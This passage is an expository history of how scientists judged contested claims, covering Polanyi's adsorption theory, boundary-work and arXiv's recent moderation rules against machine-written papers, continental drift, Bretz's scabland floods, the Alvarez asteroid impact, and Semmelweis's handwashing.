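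Leading scientists, including Albert Einstein, rejected Polanyi's theory anyway. They believed that only electrical forces could attract molecules to a surface, and that the first layer of molecules would screen any others from these forces. Irving Langmuir's rival theory, in which gas forms a layer one molecule thick, fit this belief. Then in 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain a type of attraction between molecules that a first layer does not screen. This removed the main objection to Polanyi's theory, but most chemists continued to ignore it for another two decades. It is now accepted in the study of porous materials.

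Polanyi told this story in *Science* in 1963. He called the rejection a mistake, but he didn't think science could have avoided it, because a community without a prevailing view of what is plausible would be swamped by worthless work.

Polanyi's critics could reply that his own case counts against him. Shared judgements of plausibility protect errors as well as truths, and they feel the same in both cases to the people who make them. Einstein was presumably about as confident about adsorption as Shapley was about Venus. Polanyi shows that science needs some filter of this kind, but not that it has to be as strict as it was in his day, or that scientists should leave a judgement unexamined for twenty years after its basis has collapsed.

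An outsider can still find differences between the two cases. Shapley relied on mechanics that astronomers had tested against the planets for over two centuries, and those mechanics ruled out the events Velikovsky described, whatever the ancient texts meant. Polanyi's opponents relied on an assumption about forces between molecules, which physicists could not yet explain well. Polanyi also offered a formula that any laboratory with some charcoal and a pressure gauge could test, while Velikovsky offered nothing comparable. A judgment that a claim is implausible deserves more trust when it rests on well-tested knowledge and the claim would be hard to check. Neither condition held for Polanyi's theory, and the chemists who set it aside could have seen this at the time.

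### Boundary-work and the exclusion of parapsychologists

The quarrel over Macmillan's catalogue was as much about where a book belonged as about whether it was true. Sociologists call this kind of activity **boundary-work**, a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983 for the ways scientists describe science to set it apart from other activities. Philosophers had long looked for a single feature, such as testability, that separates science from everything else. Gieryn instead studied how scientists draw the line when something is at stake, and found that they do it for three purposes.

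One purpose of boundary-work is to extend scientists' authority into areas that others control. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more authority and public money for science, stressed that it was practical and based on experiment when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Another purpose is to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. A third is to protect scientists' independence. In 1982, when American officials wanted to restrict publications that might help the Soviet Union, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences responded by separating basic science, which it wanted left open, from technology of military use.

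Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch had already described an exclusion in progress in their 1979 study of how scientists treated parapsychologists. They distinguished the places where scientists are supposed to settle questions, such as journals and laboratories, from the places where they gossip, raise money and write for the public. In principle only the first should affect what counts as knowledge, but critics of parapsychology used both. Some journals refused papers on the subject, and some scientists announced that no evidence would convince them. Others associated the experimenters with occultists or suggested that they must be cheating. In 1955 the chemist George Price argued in *Science* that fraud was always a more likely explanation than a breach of natural law, which allowed him to accuse experimenters without evidence against any particular one.

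The parapsychologists responded by becoming as much like other scientists as they could. They adopted statistics, founded journals with referees and in 1969 gained admission to the AAAS. Collins and Pinch concluded that nothing unscientific was happening on either side. Physicists and biologists who disagree also gossip about their opponents and doubt their competence, but textbooks leave this out.

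### How arXiv moderates, and what machine-written papers changed

Modern physicists mostly exclude people more quietly than the critics of parapsychology did, through arXiv's moderators and endorsement system. *Math Endorsement*, an arXiv help page, says the system verifies that contributors "belong to the scientific community".

arXiv used to reject few papers outright. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) cites an analysis showing that moderators rejected slightly less than 1 per cent of all physics submissions between July 2014 and June 2015. This figure makes arXiv look more open than it is. Reyes-Galindo notes that the server's categories serve specific research communities, so work that opposes those communities hardly ever gets in, and that the count leaves out people who can't find a sponsor or don't try. Brian Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize for work on superconductors and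 later took up the paranormal, accuses arXiv of blacklisting. He complains that it automatically moves papers on topics such as cold fusion and consciousness to "general physics" if it accepts them at all.

Since 2025 the server has faced a different problem. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes much of the growth to AI tools that help people write papers faster. A language model can give any paper the vocabulary and format of its field, so moderators now learn much less from a quick check of style.

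arXiv has changed its rules four times in response. On 31 October 2025 *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. In January 2026 a university email address stopped being enough for a newcomer. According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time authors now need the endorsement of an established author in their field, which Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, presented as a measure against fraud.

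In May arXiv set a penalty of a year's suspension for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real data. CERN Courier (2026) reports that many suspended authors will then have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv treats them normally again. One reaction was the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. A careful cheat can avoid the penalty by deleting the note and checking the references.

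In October arXiv limited each person to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who advises the server, blaming a small proportion of authors for taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. Total submissions did not fall at first, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counted 42,000 papers in October.

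None of these rules requires a moderator to judge whether a paper's argument is sound, but they affect different people. The monthly limit mainly restrains prolific authors and doesn't affect an outsider with one paper. Established authors can ignore the endorsement rule, but someone with an unusual idea and no contacts has to persuade a specialist to vouch for them. As polished writing becomes easier to produce, arXiv relies more on personal connections, and an unknown author with a sound claim has fewer ways to stand out.

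### Does a social exclusion have to be an unfair one?

Velikovsky's supporters emphasized the sociology. Whether a judgement is sound is a separate question from how a community reached it, although evidence can seem to have had little to do with the result when scientists keep people out through gossip, catalogues and sponsors. Edinburgh's anatomists had professional reasons to get rid of the phrenologists, and the phrenologists were also wrong about the skull. Collins and Pinch deliberately described both sides in the same terms, without assuming that either was right. This was a good way to see how the dispute worked, but it can't establish whether telepathy exists.

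Collins came to see this as a problem. In later work on fringe physics, he, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo acknowledged that sociologists who had spent decades showing how the boundary of science is made had few arguments left for defending it when a government needed to know whose advice to take. They looked for a difference in how mainstream and fringe groups behave. Mainstream physicists are expected to be original, but also to accept most of what their colleagues have established. The dissidents they studied prized individual insight so highly that a hundred critics of relativity might hold a hundred incompatible theories and feel no need to settle on one. This distinction fits the relativity critics well, but it would be less useful for identifying a fringe group whose members agreed with each other.

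A social criterion is defensible if it correlates well enough with quality and people who fail it have another way to be heard. Having a sponsor probably meets the first condition in physics, where most people who can do the work know others who do it. It is doubtful that arXiv meets the second, because outsiders can publish in a journal or on a personal website but may find few readers there.

By the same standard, the scientists of 1950 had excellent grounds for disbelieving Velikovsky, and a summary was enough for astronomers to decline to read further. They were also entitled to tell the public so, and to object when Macmillan put the book in its science catalogue. Polanyi's argument covers all of this, because it concerns what scientists accept from one another. But they were wrong to threaten the publisher's textbook sales. Polanyi's argument doesn't extend to that threat, which could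 have worked equally well against a sound book and gave readers no reason to think that Velikovsky was wrong.

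## Geologists and drifting continents, giant floods and asteroid impact

Astronomers rejected Velikovsky's wandering planets on the basis of a magazine preview. Geologists took far longer to judge three strange claims about the Earth's past, and eventually accepted the main point of each. Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that continents move. J Harlen Bretz argued from 1923 that a giant flood had carved part of Washington State. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez, with two colleagues, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. A long-standing rule of geological method made all three claims suspect.

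### Explaining the past by the present

Uniformitarianism is the rule that geologists should explain the past by processes they can see at work today. The British geologist Charles Lyell made it the basis of the field in the 1830s. For example, a river that deepens its valley slightly each year can eventually cut a canyon without a catastrophe. Some earlier writers had used catastrophes to defend a biblical account of the Earth. According to National Geographic (2017), Bretz's colleagues saw his flood as a return to those dark ages.

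The rule combines two easily confused ideas. All sciences assume that the laws of nature stay the same. Lyell added that geological processes had always worked at roughly their present strength, a claim about history that could be false. A flood larger than any on record would contradict his claim without breaking any law of physics. Baker (2008), in *The Spokane Flood debates*, argues that Lyell's version damaged geology because it limited which answers geologists were willing to look for.

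Geologists objected to continental drift because nobody had seen a continent move or knew of a force that could move one. They also used the present positions of the continents to work out ancient climates and seas, and drift would have taken away that fixed reference. Violence was not among their objections, since drift was slow.

### Wegener's evidence and his missing force

In 1912 many geologists thought that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, wrinkling its crust into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. They supposed that the same fossils occur on both sides of an ocean because animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Both ideas faced objections. Radioactive rocks give off heat, so the Earth might not be cooling fast enough to shrink much. Measurements of gravity indicated that continents float on denser rock, a balance called isostasy, so a bridge of light continental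 rock should not sink into the heavier ocean floor. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, concludes that the time was right for a new theory. She quotes the geologist Reginald Daly, who complained in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building."

Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass. By the fourth edition of his book in 1929, he had gathered evidence from several fields. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, are found only in southern Africa and eastern South America. Folded rocks near Cape Town continue in Argentina. About 300 million years ago, ice scraped the ground in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. Some of these areas now lie in the tropics, but a single ice cap could have covered them if they had all been close to the South Pole. Wegener compared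 the match to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print continue across the tear.

Wegener had no good explanation of what moved the continents. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed them towards the equator and that tides dragged them westwards, so that they ploughed through the ocean floor. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, calculated in the 1920s that these forces were far too weak. The push towards the equator is at most a few millionths of a continent's weight. Across a continent 5,000 kilometres wide, it adds up to a pressure of a few atmospheres, while crushing solid rock takes a thousand or more. Jeffreys also found that a tidal drag strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year.

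Jeffreys was right about both forces, and no geologist today thinks that continents plough through the sea floor. But his calculations did not rule out other causes of drift. He went on to argue, wrongly, that the Earth's interior was too stiff to flow.

Wegener hoped to avoid the question of force by measuring the movement directly. He compared the longitudes that expeditions to north-east Greenland had recorded in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Greenland seemed to have moved about 1,200 metres west between the last two, or 32 metres a year, and new observations in the 1920s, timed by radio, seemed to confirm a similar speed. The true speed is about two centimetres a year, less than a thousandth of his result. Longitude is calculated by comparing local time with the time at a reference point, and at that latitude an error of one second shifts the position by over a hundred metres. The older expeditions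 had taken their time from the Moon's position and could easily have been ten seconds out. Wegener had little reason to distrust the result, because he believed that Greenland had separated from Europe within the last 100,000 years.

### Why most geologists did not accept drift

Some of the criticism of Wegener was personal, which gives some basis to the popular story, repeated by Discover, that geologists were blindly hostile to him. In 1922 the British geologist Philip Lake wrote that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (reprinted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*). But Lake was reviewing the theory at length in a geological journal, and Wegener's errors over Greenland suggest that he accepted favourable evidence too readily.

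Drift also had able supporters. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, travelled to South America in 1923 and found that its rocks matched those of southern Africa layer by layer. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes, a British expert on radioactivity, suggested a better mechanism, in which radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating. The rock rises, carries the continents along as it spreads sideways, and then sinks again. This is close to the modern explanation.

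In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. The organiser, the Dutch geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory, but most of the American speakers did not. One of them, Rollin Chamberlin, repeated a colleague's remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting everything geologists had learned in the previous seventy years. Historians have often treated the meeting as the moment when Americans turned against drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had discussed the theory extensively before 1926. It also argues that the papers against Wegener were not strong enough to justify rejecting every form of drift.

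Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, asks why Americans called the theory "unscientific" when Europeans were more receptive. She points to American standards of method rather than the missing mechanism, since geologists had accepted ice ages without knowing their cause, and Holmes's mechanism for drift changed few minds. American geologists admired an approach that Thomas Chamberlin, Rollin's father, had set out in 1890, in which an investigator considers several explanations at once to avoid becoming attached to one. They saw a book that argued for a single grand theory as bad practice. This helps explain why Americans were so united, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the critics Lake and Jeffreys were British.

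Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a four-volume history of the sixty-year debate, is more sympathetic to the opponents of drift. In his account, each side kept finding real difficulties in the other's theory. Geologists mostly held out until the 1960s, when the supporters of drift first had a solution in which nobody could find a serious fault.

Šešelja examines whether drift deserved more work even though geologists could reasonably doubt it, both in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach* and in a separate study with the philosopher Erik Weber. Her tests include whether a theory explains something important, connects with other fields, and offers researchers ways to tackle its own problems. Drift explained the matching fossils and the traces of ice, and its supporters improved it during the 1920s and 1930s, notably with Holmes's mechanism.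 Šešelja and Weber conclude that geologists could reasonably decline to accept drift at that time, but not dismiss it as unworthy of further work.

Šešelja also gives a general reason for working on theories that nobody yet accepts. Even well-supported theories sometimes fail, and scientists then need alternatives that someone has already developed. This reason applied strongly to geology in the 1920s, when the theories of a shrinking Earth and of sunken land bridges were both failing.

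### What the sea floor added

The evidence that ended the thirty-year silence on drift came largely from places geologists could not reach in Wegener's day. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. The next year Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews explained how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and lava records the field's direction as it cools. If Hess was right, the sea floor should have matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge.

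Geologists can also use the stripes to calculate how fast the sea floor moves. The last full reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, so if its trace lies eight kilometres from a ridge, the floor on that side has moved about one centimetre a year. In 1966 surveys from the research ship *Eltanin* showed almost perfectly symmetrical stripes in the South Pacific, and most geologists accepted drift within a few years. The resulting theory, plate tectonics, holds that continents ride on large moving plates and do not have to push through anything.

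The sociologist Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that this evidence explains the change. Distinguished scientists still rejected drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, and a survey published in 1978 found that geologists' acceptance of the theory depended little on how well they knew the literature. Pellegrini thinks opinion changed because people with a more dynamic view of nature had gained the important university posts. The 1964 meeting is weak support for this because it took place before the best magnetic surveys. The survey of geologists is stronger support, but a fossil specialist could accept drift on the word of colleagues who had studied the sea floor. Polanyi thought scientists normally rely on one another in this way.

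### Bretz's flood

The channelled scablands of eastern Washington are tracts of bare black basalt, cut into a maze of dry canyons between hills of fine soil. Around 1909 Bretz, then a schoolteacher in Seattle, saw on a new map a huge dry waterfall with no river leading to it. He then trained as a geologist at Chicago and began taking students to the region in 1922.

Bretz's first paper on the scablands, in 1923, described enormous flows of water but did not mention a catastrophe. His second, the same year, proposed that a single great flood had swept across the plateau near the end of the ice age. Bretz had just gained a permanent post and an editor's job at the *Journal of Geology*. According to Baker (2023), in *J Harlen Bretz*, this allowed him to approve his own paper. A less well-placed author might have had trouble publishing it.

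Bretz's case rested on how many odd features one flood could explain. Water had spilled over the ridges between valleys in hundreds of places, so it must have filled the valleys to the brim. It had left mounds of gravel more than 30 metres high, shaped like the bars in a river bed. Bretz also named a test that could have proved him wrong. If the flood had happened, the water must have drained into the Snake and Columbia rivers and left traces there. He found signs that the flood had stood more than 200 metres above the present river at Wallula Gap, where all the channels met. His colleague D. F. Higgins used the depth and slope to estimate a flow of nearly two million cubic metres per second, about ten times that of the Amazon.

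Bretz did not know where the water had come from. He suggested a sudden warming that melted the ice sheet, or a volcano erupting beneath it, as happens on a smaller scale in Iceland.

### The meeting in Washington

On 12 January 1927 Bretz presented his case to the Geological Society of Washington, to an audience mainly from the United States Geological Survey. National Geographic says the country's leading geologists had invited him there for a "beatdown". Baker agrees that several critics came with prepared attacks, but the attacks he describes were uneven in quality.

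William Alden, who had never visited the area, objected to the amount of water and to the idea that all the channels had formed at about the same time. James Gilluly calculated that neither warming nor a volcano could have supplied enough water. This was a fair and important criticism, because Bretz had no other source to offer. G. R. Mansfield doubted that a short flood could cut so much basalt. Bretz had partly answered this objection in 1924, when he described how a powerful river plucks out blocks of cracked rock.

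Other critics had worked in the region themselves. McKnight had mapped part of it in 1921 and 1922. In *The Spokane Flood* (1927), he praised Bretz's descriptions and limited his objections to the places he knew best. Oscar Meinzer had studied the groundwater of the Quincy Basin, where four spillways start at about the same height. Bretz explained this by a single lake of floodwater overflowing in four places at once. Although Meinzer knew the area, he preferred a strained explanation to a large flood. He thought an ordinary river had cut the spillways one after another, and that movements of the Earth had later brought them level.

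Joseph Pardee, who could have answered Gilluly, was in the audience. In 1910 he had described Lake Missoula, an ice-age lake in Montana that held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water behind an ice dam. At the rate Higgins had calculated, the lake would have taken twelve or thirteen days to drain. Pardee had suggested it to Bretz as a possible source of the floodwater in a 1925 letter, but he made only a minor comment at the meeting. Bretz suspected that Alden, Pardee's superior, had discouraged him. In a 1922 memorandum, Alden advised against "premature publication" of Pardee's findings in the scablands, which supports Bretz's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

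Bretz resisted the suggestion too. He thought the lake was too young and too small, and that ice had blocked the way. By 1928 he had changed his mind, and his critics could no longer object that the flood had no source.

### From dismissal to giant ripples

Many geologists continued to resist Bretz's flood theory after 1930. Some hardly looked at the evidence. Charles Keyes explained the canyons after a cursory study of maps, and E. T. Hodge spent years promoting a theory that glaciers and diverted streams had formed them, which he published only in outline. When Hodge debated Bretz in Pullman, Washington, Bretz suggested that everyone drive to the nearby scablands. On the way, he sieved the soil through a kitchen colander. High on the slopes it was pure silt, but below a certain level it contained pebbles that only deep water could have left.

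Richard Foster Flint of Yale was a more serious opponent. He had worked in the region for four summers, and in 1938 he argued that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had made the landscape. He thought Bretz's gravel bars were the worn remains of river terraces. He pointed to similar scablands on the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had proposed an unusual flood. Flint treated this as evidence that there had not been one, although nobody had looked. In 1968 Harold Malde showed that a giant flood had carved those scablands as well.

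Opinion began to shift at a meeting in Seattle in June 1940, where Pardee described gravel ripples on the floor of Lake Missoula. They were shaped like the ripples a current makes in sand, but were up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart, which meant that the lake had emptied very suddenly. Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience pointed to the scablands. Flint had missed the talk, and when he led a field trip to the scablands afterwards, other geologists answered him at each stop with an explanation based on the flood.

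Bretz returned in 1952, at nearly 70, with a colleague whose job was to doubt every interpretation. New maps and aerial photographs showed giant ripples on the gravel bars, including a bar that Flint had called a terrace. In 1979 the Geological Society of America gave Bretz its highest award, the Penrose Medal.

Bretz was wrong about the number of floods. The Spokesman-Review reports that the ice dam is now thought to have broken and re-formed dozens of times over about 2,000 years. He was also less isolated than the legend suggests. *Conclusion* (2023) describes strong support in the 1920s and 1930s from scientists, teachers and newspapers in the north-west, where people could see the landscape for themselves.

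Baker knew and admired Bretz, and relied partly on Bretz's memories of events fifty years earlier. Even allowing for this, his history supports a mixed judgment of Bretz's critics. In 1927 geologists had good reason to ask where the water came from, and Bretz could not tell them. But their preference for any slow process, however contrived, was prejudice, and it became harder to excuse once they knew about the lake.

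### The iridium layer

The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a layer of clay near Gubbio in Italy had taken to form. The layer is about one centimetre thick and marks the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs and about half of all groups of living things died out. His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring how much meteorite dust the clay contained, since they assumed such dust had fallen at a steady rate. They could detect the dust by its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites.

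The chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel measured 28 elements by bombarding samples with neutrons and recording the gamma rays. The levels of 27 rose and fell together, but iridium jumped in the clay. Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, reported increases of about 30 times in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. They checked whether clay simply collects iridium, but detected none in two older clay layers nearby. Sea water also could not have supplied enough iridium.

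They then tested whether the iridium came from an exploding star. Such an explosion should also have produced about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand of iridium, and they found none. The two natural isotopes of iridium also occurred in the same proportions as elsewhere in the solar system. These results suggested an asteroid or something similar. They estimated its mass from the iridium per square centimetre, the area of the Earth and the iridium content of meteorites, and three other methods gave comparable sizes. They settled on a diameter of 10 kilometres, give or take 4. They argued that an impact that large would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for several years, killing plants and then the animals that depended on them.

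Uniformitarians could object that nobody had ever seen such an event. The Alvarez group answered that asteroids cross the Earth's orbit and one of this size should hit about once every 100 million years, so impacts are an ordinary process over geological time.

They drew risky predictions from their theory. The clay should differ in composition from the clay in the limestone above and below it, and they had already confirmed that it did. A crater about 200 kilometres wide should exist, unless the asteroid had hit ocean floor that had since sunk into the Earth. Fossils in New Mexico seemed to show that dinosaurs had outlived the plankton, but the group predicted that this would prove wrong. They also admitted that the iridium level in Denmark was about eight times what their simplest calculation allowed.

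The editor of *Science* told Alvarez and colleagues that he had published several explanations of the extinction in recent years and that at most one could be right. He published theirs too, after making them shorten it. They recalled that other research groups had begun work soon after the team's first talks in 1979.

### Volcanoes and the crater at Chicxulub

The main rival theory was that volcanoes caused the extinction. Eruptions in India had produced the vast lava flows of the Deccan Traps around the same time, and volcanoes release gases that can change the climate. In 1983 researchers found iridium in particles from Kilauea in Hawaii, so iridium alone could not show whether an asteroid or volcanoes were responsible. Stronger evidence for an impact came in 1984, when Bruce Bohor and colleagues found that quartz grains in the boundary clay had fine parallel fractures, which form under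 extreme, sudden pressure. Geologists had already seen such grains at meteorite craters and nuclear test sites.

Fossil experts objected that many species seemed to fade out before the clay formed. Sampling explained part of this, because if a species leaves few fossils, the last one found will probably be older than the last animal that lived. Further searching in Spain turned up ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, much closer to the boundary than earlier collectors had found them.

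In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified the crater, which lies buried at Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Glencoe's *Chemistry* gives estimates of 160 to 240 kilometres for its width, close to the prediction. Two geophysicists working for the Mexican oil company, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, had suggested at a conference in 1981 that the structure might be an impact crater. Few people looking for the crater noticed, which delayed its identification by most of a decade.

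Almost all specialists now accept that the impact happened, and most consider it the main cause of the extinction. They still disagree about how much the Indian eruptions contributed. Two 2019 studies dated the lavas precisely but reached different conclusions about whether the largest eruptions came before or after the impact. Researchers also debate whether dinosaurs were already in decline, and how much dust, soot and sulphur each contributed to the darkness.

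### Why one claim was tested so much sooner

| Claim | Time to wide acceptance | Evidence that largely ended the dispute | Had critics looked at the field evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | About 55 years | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor | Many knew their own regions, but few had compared continents |
| Scabland floods | 30 to 40 years | Giant ripples, with Lake Missoula as the source | Some had, including Meinzer and Flint, but Alden had not |
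| Asteroid impact | About 11 years | Shocked quartz and the Chicxulub crater | Yes, many had studied the fossils or the clay |

The Alvarez group gave other scientists something specific to measure. The boundary clay is exposed on land in many countries, and any laboratory with access to a reactor could test it for iridium. A high reading in a new place supported the theory, and repeated failures to find one would have counted against it, so even rival scientists who expected the theory to fail had a reason to do the work. Luis Alvarez's reputation and his Berkeley laboratory also helped, and by 1980 geologists had recently seen continental drift proved right.

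Wegener mostly offered a new explanation for facts that geologists already knew and could explain, though badly, in other ways. The only new measurement he proposed, of Greenland's drift, was beyond the instruments of the 1920s, because Greenland moves only about 40 centimetres in twenty years. The decisive evidence lay under the oceans. Geologists in 1926 could not have obtained it, however open-minded they were, because mapping it required magnetometers that a ship could tow, which were later developed from wartime devices for finding submarines.

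The test of Bretz's flood claim was delayed mainly because critics did not go to look, or went expecting to find ordinary rivers. Instruments were not the obstacle, since the evidence was in plain view within a few hours' drive of a university, and Pardee could have reported the ripples years earlier.

Geologists could also have given drift more attention. Du Toit's comparison of two continents needed one experienced geologist and some months of travel, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for it. More such expeditions would not have found the force that moves continents, but they could have shown whether the match between distant rocks was a coincidence, and even a sceptic could have justified the cost.

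## Semmelweis, Marshall and disputed medical proof

Doctors, unlike geologists studying continental drift, can change what they do to patients and count the results. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian obstetrician, did this in Vienna in 1847 when he made his colleagues disinfect their hands before examining women in labour. Barry Marshall did it in Perth in the 1980s when he gave antibiotics to people with ulcers. Historians and philosophers now dispute how good the proof was in each case and why doctors resisted it, although popular versions of both stories describe a stubborn profession refusing to accept obvious proof.

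### Two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that mothers catch during or soon after giving birth. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) puts the average mortality from it in the 1840s at about 10 per cent in the first of the Vienna General Hospital's two maternity clinics, and at little more than 3 per cent in the second. Doctors and medical students worked in the first clinic and midwives in the second. The day of the week a woman arrived determined her clinic, so the two groups of women should have been much alike. The authorities also made the clinics swap wards, but mortality remained higher in the first clinic.

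Semmelweis, the first clinic's chief assistant, ruled out overcrowding because the second clinic was more crowded. Some people thought that a priest frightened the women by ringing a bell on his way to the dying, so Semmelweis asked him to stop, but mortality didn't change. Then Jakob Kolletschka, a professor, died after a student accidentally pricked his finger during an autopsy. The report on Kolletschka's body described the same changes that pathologists saw in women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who did dissections while the midwives did not, were carrying something from the corpses to the women they examined.

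At the end of May 1847 Semmelweis began requiring everyone to disinfect their hands in a chlorine solution on entering the ward. Friedrich Wieger, a visiting obstetrician from Strasbourg, saw them scrubbing their fingernails with a brush. In October a woman with an infected cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the doctors started their rounds, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her developed the fever. He realised that living patients could also be a source of the fever, and ordered disinfection before every examination.

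Each year from 1840 to 1846, more than 7 per cent of mothers in the first clinic died, at least 238 women a year. In 1848, the first full year of disinfection, 45 of 3,556 mothers died, or 1.27 per cent. At a rate of 7 per cent, about 250 would have died.

### A misleading first report

Doctors elsewhere first heard of the discovery through a much weaker comparison. In December 1847 Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese physician who supported Semmelweis, announced in a medical journal that disinfection had reduced mortality from 18 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, show that he based the first figure on April and May 1847 alone, when the fever was severe. Mortality had been 3.21 per cent in January, 1.02 or 1.98 per cent in February (sources differ) and 3.6 per cent in March. Nobody was using chlorine then, yet mortality was about as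 low as the rate Hebra credited to it. The second figure, an average for June to November, also hid that autumn's outbreaks.

Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, give a fairer comparison for 1847. By their count, 7.8 per cent of mothers died in the first five months of the year and 3.04 per cent in the last seven, which is still a large fall. But Scholl notes that monthly mortality in the first clinic had ranged from 1 or 2 per cent to 30, so a sceptic could easily attribute a few better months to chance.

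### Was Semmelweis a poor reasoner?

Tulodziecki (2013) argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, which would make his rejection much less puzzling. According to Kadar and Croft, she argues that doctors rejected his final theory partly because he had already insisted twice that he knew the only cause of childbed fever. He had supposedly blamed corpses first, then added tissue decaying inside the mother, and only later reached his final theory, that any decaying animal matter could cause the disease.

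Kadar and Croft reply that this sequence never happened. Semmelweis suspected corpses first, but he never published a theory that blamed them alone. Hebra's notice of 1847 already mentioned other sources of infection. So did Wieger's article of April 1849, which described a midwife who had infected many women with one badly cleaned sponge. In May 1850, after others had described the rest of his theory, Semmelweis first spoke in public about tissue decaying inside the mother.

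This reply is convincing about the order of events because it relies on dated publications, but it doesn't answer Tulodziecki's broader criticism of Semmelweis's reasoning. Semmelweis maintained that decaying matter caused every case of the fever, although some women still died after he introduced chlorine. He attributed some cases to matter from the mother's own body, which made his claim very hard to refute.

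Scholl defends Semmelweis as a careful reasoner about causes, and points to the long numerical tables that later editors often cut from his book. Many doctors blamed the fever on something in the atmosphere, so Semmelweis listed the highest and lowest mortality for each calendar month from 1841 to 1847. He found that each month's mortality was low in some years and high in others. January's, for example, ranged from 3.21 per cent in 1847 to 20.84 per cent in 1842. Scholl admits that Semmelweis's opponents could answer this, because textbooks already taught that the atmosphere might do harm only in combination with local conditions, which could differ between two clinics in the same hospital. The exchange of wards was harder for them to explain.

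### What the documents of 1849 and 1850 record

Kadar and Croft think the main reason for the rejection was doubt that disinfection had caused the fall in deaths. Wieger's article included the yearly figures for 1840 to 1848, and in 1850 an editorial writer at the *Gazette médicale de Paris* questioned what they showed, without calling the theory false. He wrote that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance", since everyone knew that epidemics of childbed fever came and went. Johann Klein, the head of the first clinic, made the same objection in documents from the Austrian archives. Even a sympathetic visitor from Kiel told his chief that one could not say for certain that disinfection was the cause.

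Semmelweis responded to this objection by experimenting on animals. In 1849 he introduced infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven of them developed changes like those in the women who had died. Ernst Brücke, a professor in Vienna, ran a second series in 1850. His results were ambiguous, and he advised Semmelweis to go back to collecting evidence in the clinic.

The objection was strong against Hebra's figures but weak against Wieger's, because a run of luck would have had to last a year and a half and bring deaths far below those of the best year since 1840. According to Lynøe and colleagues, the second clinic's mortality in 1848 was 1.33 per cent, less than half its earlier average, so the year may have been a mild one in both clinics. But the first clinic's mortality fell to about an eighth of its earlier average, and the gap between the two disappeared. The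 Paris writer could still fairly say that this didn't prove the whole theory, but it was more than enough to justify trying chlorine in other hospitals.

### Accepted ideas, injured pride and a late book

Lynøe and colleagues attribute the resistance to Semmelweis mainly to the authority of established doctors and their theories. In Klingvall's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?*, an article from Uppsala University, Juth calls it "eminence-based, rather than evidence-based". Most doctors on the Continent believed that diseases like childbed fever came from bad air and had several causes acting together. Semmelweis named a single cause, carried on doctors' own hands, which implied that they had killed thousands of their patients.

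There is contemporary evidence that Semmelweis's theory clashed with accepted ideas. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the tiny amount of matter under a fingernail could not kill anyone. Guilt is also a plausible motive for rejecting the theory, but this is an inference from the doctors' situation, since people rarely write down that they are rejecting a theory to protect their pride. Lynøe and colleagues compare the case with that of the surgeon Joseph Lister, whose antiseptic spray won acceptance quickly. The spray was directed at the air above the wound, so it did not implicate the surgeon. But Lister also wrote after Louis Pasteur had proposed that microbes cause disease, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

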